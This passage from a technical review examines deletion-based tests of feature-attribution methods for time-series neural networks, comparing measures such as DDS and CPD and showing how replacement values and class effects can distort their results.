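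The pattern of removals can also reveal the label. If an attribution method always ranks the first reading highest in one class and the last reading highest in the other, the new network can tell the classes apart by where the blank is. Its accuracy stays high even if the removed readings contained all the original evidence.

ROAR also takes a lot of computation, because it requires training a new network for each attribution method and each number of inputs removed. A related test by Turbé and colleagues adds the replacement noise to the training data. Šimić and colleagues object that someone choosing an attribution method for a network that is already trained often can't retrain it.

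### Removing the least important inputs too

Šimić and colleagues leave the network unchanged and add a control by removing inputs from a series twice, once starting with those ranked most important and once with those ranked least important. If the prediction collapses equally fast both times, the replacement values are probably causing the drop, or the ranking is no better than random. Simic, Sabol and Veas had already argued in an earlier paper, *Perturbation Effect*, that the usual measure is misleading for time series.

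Their measure compares the two orders and gives early steps more weight:

$$\text{DDS} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (L_i - M_i)\left(\frac{n-i+1}{n}\right)^3$$

Here $M_i$ is the probability of the predicted class after $i$ steps of removing inputs, starting with the most important, and $L_i$ is the same probability when the least important inputs are removed first. With 20 steps, the tenth step has a weight of only 0.17. The score is the sum divided by its largest possible value, so a perfect score is 1. A negative score means the ranking is reversed.

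Consistency is the share of series with a positive score minus the share with a negative one. The final index is the harmonic mean of the absolute values of the average score and the consistency, or 0 if their signs differ. For example, an average score of 0.3 and a consistency of 0.9 give an index of 0.45.

The study covers five datasets with one measurement per step, 12 attribution methods including a random one, and 23 kinds of replacement. Of the five network designs, only the LSTM is recurrent. The others are two convolutional networks (ResNet and Inception), a simple feed-forward network and a Transformer designed for images. The table gives average ranks among the ten methods that work with every design, where 1 is best.

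| Method | LSTM | ResNet | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.9 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Gradient | 3.0 | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| DeepLIFT | 4.0 | 1.8 | 8.1 |
| Gradient × Input | 4.5 | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| KernelSHAP | 5.7 | 7.8 | 5.6 |
| LIME | 6.2 | 7.8 | 5.4 |
| Random | 10.0 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

Feature ablation occludes one reading at a time. The software that Šimić and colleagues used sets the reading to zero by default, and zero is also one of the three replacements they recommend for the test, so the test can repeat the change that produced the scores. Removing the least important inputs as well doesn't get rid of this circularity, so ablation's first place on the LSTM is weak evidence that its scores are correct. Perturbing the input doesn't guarantee a good rank, though, since KernelSHAP and LIME also do this and both did badly. They were run on default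 settings, which may have used too few perturbed copies for series with hundreds of readings.

On one dataset of fetal heart recordings, the LSTM was less sensitive to the replacement values than the other designs. For each kind of replacement, Šimić and colleagues recorded the best index that any attribution method achieved. This best index ranged from 0.262 to 0.772 for the LSTM, but fell to 0.012 or lower for each of the other four designs with at least one kind of replacement. The replacements included values a hundred times larger than any in the series, so this LSTM apparently handled very unfamiliar inputs better than the networks without recurrence did. Its bounded gates and activation functions may have limited the effect of these inputs, but the study did not test this.

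The best replacement also depended on the network. On the same recordings, copying neighbouring readings worked best for the LSTM and ResNet, while using the average of the series worked best for Inception and the Transformer. Šimić and colleagues conclude that the right replacement depends on what the network has learned as well as on the data, so they recommend using several replacements and giving more weight to those that best separate important from unimportant inputs.

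### One class passes and the other doesn't

An average over all predictions can hide a test that works for only one class. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, looked for this in four real datasets, using ResNet and InceptionTime. Both networks are convolutional. They removed up to half of each series in both orders and averaged the difference between the two probability curves, without giving early steps more weight. They then subtracted a penalty for differences between classes. With two classes, the adjusted score is

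$$\text{DS}_c = \overline{\text{DS}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,|\overline{\text{DS}}_1 - \overline{\text{DS}}_0|$$

If one class scores 1 and the other 0, the average is 0.5 and the adjusted score is 0. When both classes have the same number of examples, the adjusted score is the lower of the two class scores.

The next table shows the results for occlusion when the test replaces readings with zeros. FordA and FordB contain engine recordings with or without symptoms of a fault, and Wafer contains sensor readings from chip production.

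| Dataset | ResNet: average | ResNet: adjusted | InceptionTime: average | InceptionTime: adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FordA | 0.130 | 0.005 | 0.205 | −0.001 |
| FordB | 0.058 | 0.010 | 0.103 | 0.015 |
| Wafer | 0.138 | 0.013 | 0.278 | 0.016 |

For InceptionTime on FordA, an average of 0.205 therefore means a score of about 0.41 for one class and zero for the other. None of nine replacement constants between −2 and 2 gave an adjusted score above 0.002, so changing the replacement value did not solve the problem. The fourth dataset, which has seven classes, was less affected, but averaging over many pairs of classes may hide some of the differences.

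Baer and colleagues suggest that a network can come to associate a replacement value with one class. If the network associates a flat line at zero with healthy engines, replacing any part of a healthy engine's recording with zeros supports the prediction, however good the attribution is. The same could happen with the GRUs that predict death in hospital, because a zero in their input stands for an average patient, who survives. Replacing a survivor's readings with zeros may therefore hardly change the prediction, whichever readings we choose. That would help explain why removing a fifth of the record changed so few predictions, but we would need separate results for survivors and deaths to confirm it.

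The follow-up study, *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, compares deletion tests with a check against the known position of a planted pattern. It uses the same two networks on eight synthetic datasets. Within each dataset, the pattern has the same shape in both classes but is either twice as strong or twice as long in class 1. Attributions matched the pattern's position better for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets, but did better on deletion tests for class 0 in six. Across datasets and classes, the rank correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.18 to 0.29.

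Part of this disagreement may come from the test's design. In the four datasets where the patterns differ in length, the test removes 60 steps from class 1 and only 30 from class 0. But it removes equal numbers from both classes in the other four, and the two measures must still favour opposite classes in at least two of those.

Neither measure is necessarily the right one. Baer warns that a network can exploit unintended differences between the classes, such as signal statistics, and so ignore the planted pattern. These datasets may contain such a difference because the study standardises each series after adding the pattern, which shrinks the background noise more when the pattern is stronger. For a raised level covering 40% of the series, the noise then has a standard deviation of about 0.90 in class 0 and 0.71 in class 1. A network could use the noise alone to tell the classes apart,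 and an accurate attribution would then spread far beyond the planted pattern. The study does not check whether the networks relied on the noise.

### When positive and negative effects cancel

Some deletion tests remove many inputs at once and look only at the final prediction. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, point out that the effects of the removed inputs can then cancel. Take a network whose probability for its predicted class is 0.5 plus the contributions of three inputs:

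- A contributes +0.30.
- B contributes −0.28.
- C contributes +0.05.

The prediction is 0.57. An accurate ranking by size puts A and B first, while a poor ranking puts A and C first.

| Inputs removed | After the first | After the second | Overall change | Sum of the two changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| A, then C | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

If we remove both inputs at once, the poor ranking seems much better than the accurate one, because A and C change the output in the same direction. If we remove them one at a time and add up the sizes of the changes, the accurate ranking scores better.

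Jang and colleagues turn this into a measure called cumulative prediction difference, or CPD:

$$\text{CPD} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \lVert F(x_k) - F(x_{k+1}) \rVert_1$$

Here $x_k$ is the input after removing the $k$ points with the largest scores, ignoring signs, and $F$ gives the probabilities of all the classes. With two classes, each change counts twice, so the sums in the example would be 1.16 and 0.70. A companion measure, cumulative prediction preservation (CPP), removes the lowest-ranked points instead, and a lower value is better.

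They tested the argument on a single-layer GRU that uses MIMIC-III records to predict death in hospital. In the table, a lower share of unchanged predictions and a higher CPD are better.

| Method | Predictions unchanged after removing 10% at once (%) | CPD over 50 readings |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, ranked with signs | 85.5 | 0.248 |
| Integrated Gradients, ranked without signs | 97.4 | 0.342 |
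| Learned replacements | 93.0 | 0.204 |
| ContraLSP | 98.1 | 0.013 |
| TimeX++ | 99.1 | 0.027 |
| TIMING | 97.5 | 0.366 |

The first two rows use the same attributions. Ranking them with signs puts the readings that most support the prediction first, and removing those changes many more predictions. The usual test therefore depends heavily on whether the top-ranked readings push the prediction in the same direction. Jang and colleagues argue that the test has favoured unsigned masks, which tend to give a score of zero to readings that oppose the prediction.

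But the masks may just serve a different purpose. They are meant to identify readings that preserve the prediction, and hiding a reading that opposes the prediction doesn't weaken it. Such a mask may be enough for a doctor who wants to know what keeps a patient's predicted risk high, but a doctor who wants to know everything that affected the predicted risk would also need the opposing readings.

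TIMING modifies Integrated Gradients. Ordinary Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline scales the whole record up from zero, so all the readings keep their proportions to one another. TIMING keeps randomly chosen stretches at their real values, scales only the rest, and averages over many such choices. This shows how a reading matters when its usual relation to neighbouring readings is broken, and it keeps the artificial records closer to real ones. However, the scores are no longer guaranteed to add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline output.

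The improvement on the hospital records is small. TIMING's CPD was 0.366, compared with 0.342 for Integrated Gradients, each with a standard error of 0.021. When the test used averages instead of zeros, the figures were 0.177 and 0.172. On five other real datasets, tested with zeros, TIMING beat the best competing method by 1% to 110%.

CPD fixes the cancellation but is still a deletion test. It adds up every change in the output, including changes caused by unfamiliar inputs, so blanking a distractor in the subtraction task would raise it. Integrated Gradients and TIMING both use zero as their neutral value, which may improve their scores when the test also uses zero. Jang and colleagues also warn that alternating between removing positive and negative inputs can inflate CPD. Removals in the same direction have little effect once a probability is close to 0 or 1, but alternating keeps the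 probability in the middle, where each removal changes it more.

Occlusion, which had an advantage in the other tests, had a CPD of only 0.016 on the hospital GRU. Jang and colleagues say their version replaces a reading with zero or random noise. If it used noise, the test did not change readings in the same way as occlusion. These records also contain carried-forward copies of readings, which may hide the effect of removing a single one. A version of occlusion that took replacements from other patients' records scored 0.120.

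Deletion scores also disagreed with planted answers on recurrent networks. On a synthetic dataset called Switch-Feature, ContraLSP found the planted inputs with a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.85, while TIMING had a precision of 0.93 and a recall of only 0.43. Yet TIMING had the higher CPD, 0.208 compared with 0.158. Jang and colleagues give more weight to CPD because a network may not use the planted inputs.

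### What a deletion score can support

A poor deletion score does not show that an explanation is incoherent. In the three-input example, the accurate ranking changed the prediction by only 0.02. Redundant evidence, or a class that barely reacts to the replacement value, can also keep the change small when the ranking is accurate. Ismail and colleagues' finding that an LSTM's attributions were no better than random in a deletion test is therefore less conclusive than it seems. They replaced many inputs at once, did not remove the least important ones as a control, and averaged over both classes.

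Claims that a remedy works need the same care. ContraLSP changed the most predictions in Liu and colleagues' test on hospital records, but it had the lowest CPD of the 14 methods that Jang and colleagues compared on those records. TIMING came first on a measure introduced in the same paper as TIMING itself. A remedy's lead is more convincing if it holds for each class separately and with replacement values that the method did not use to compute its scores.

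A method is even more convincing if it also passes a test with a known answer, as LRP did on subtraction by assigning all relevance to the signal.
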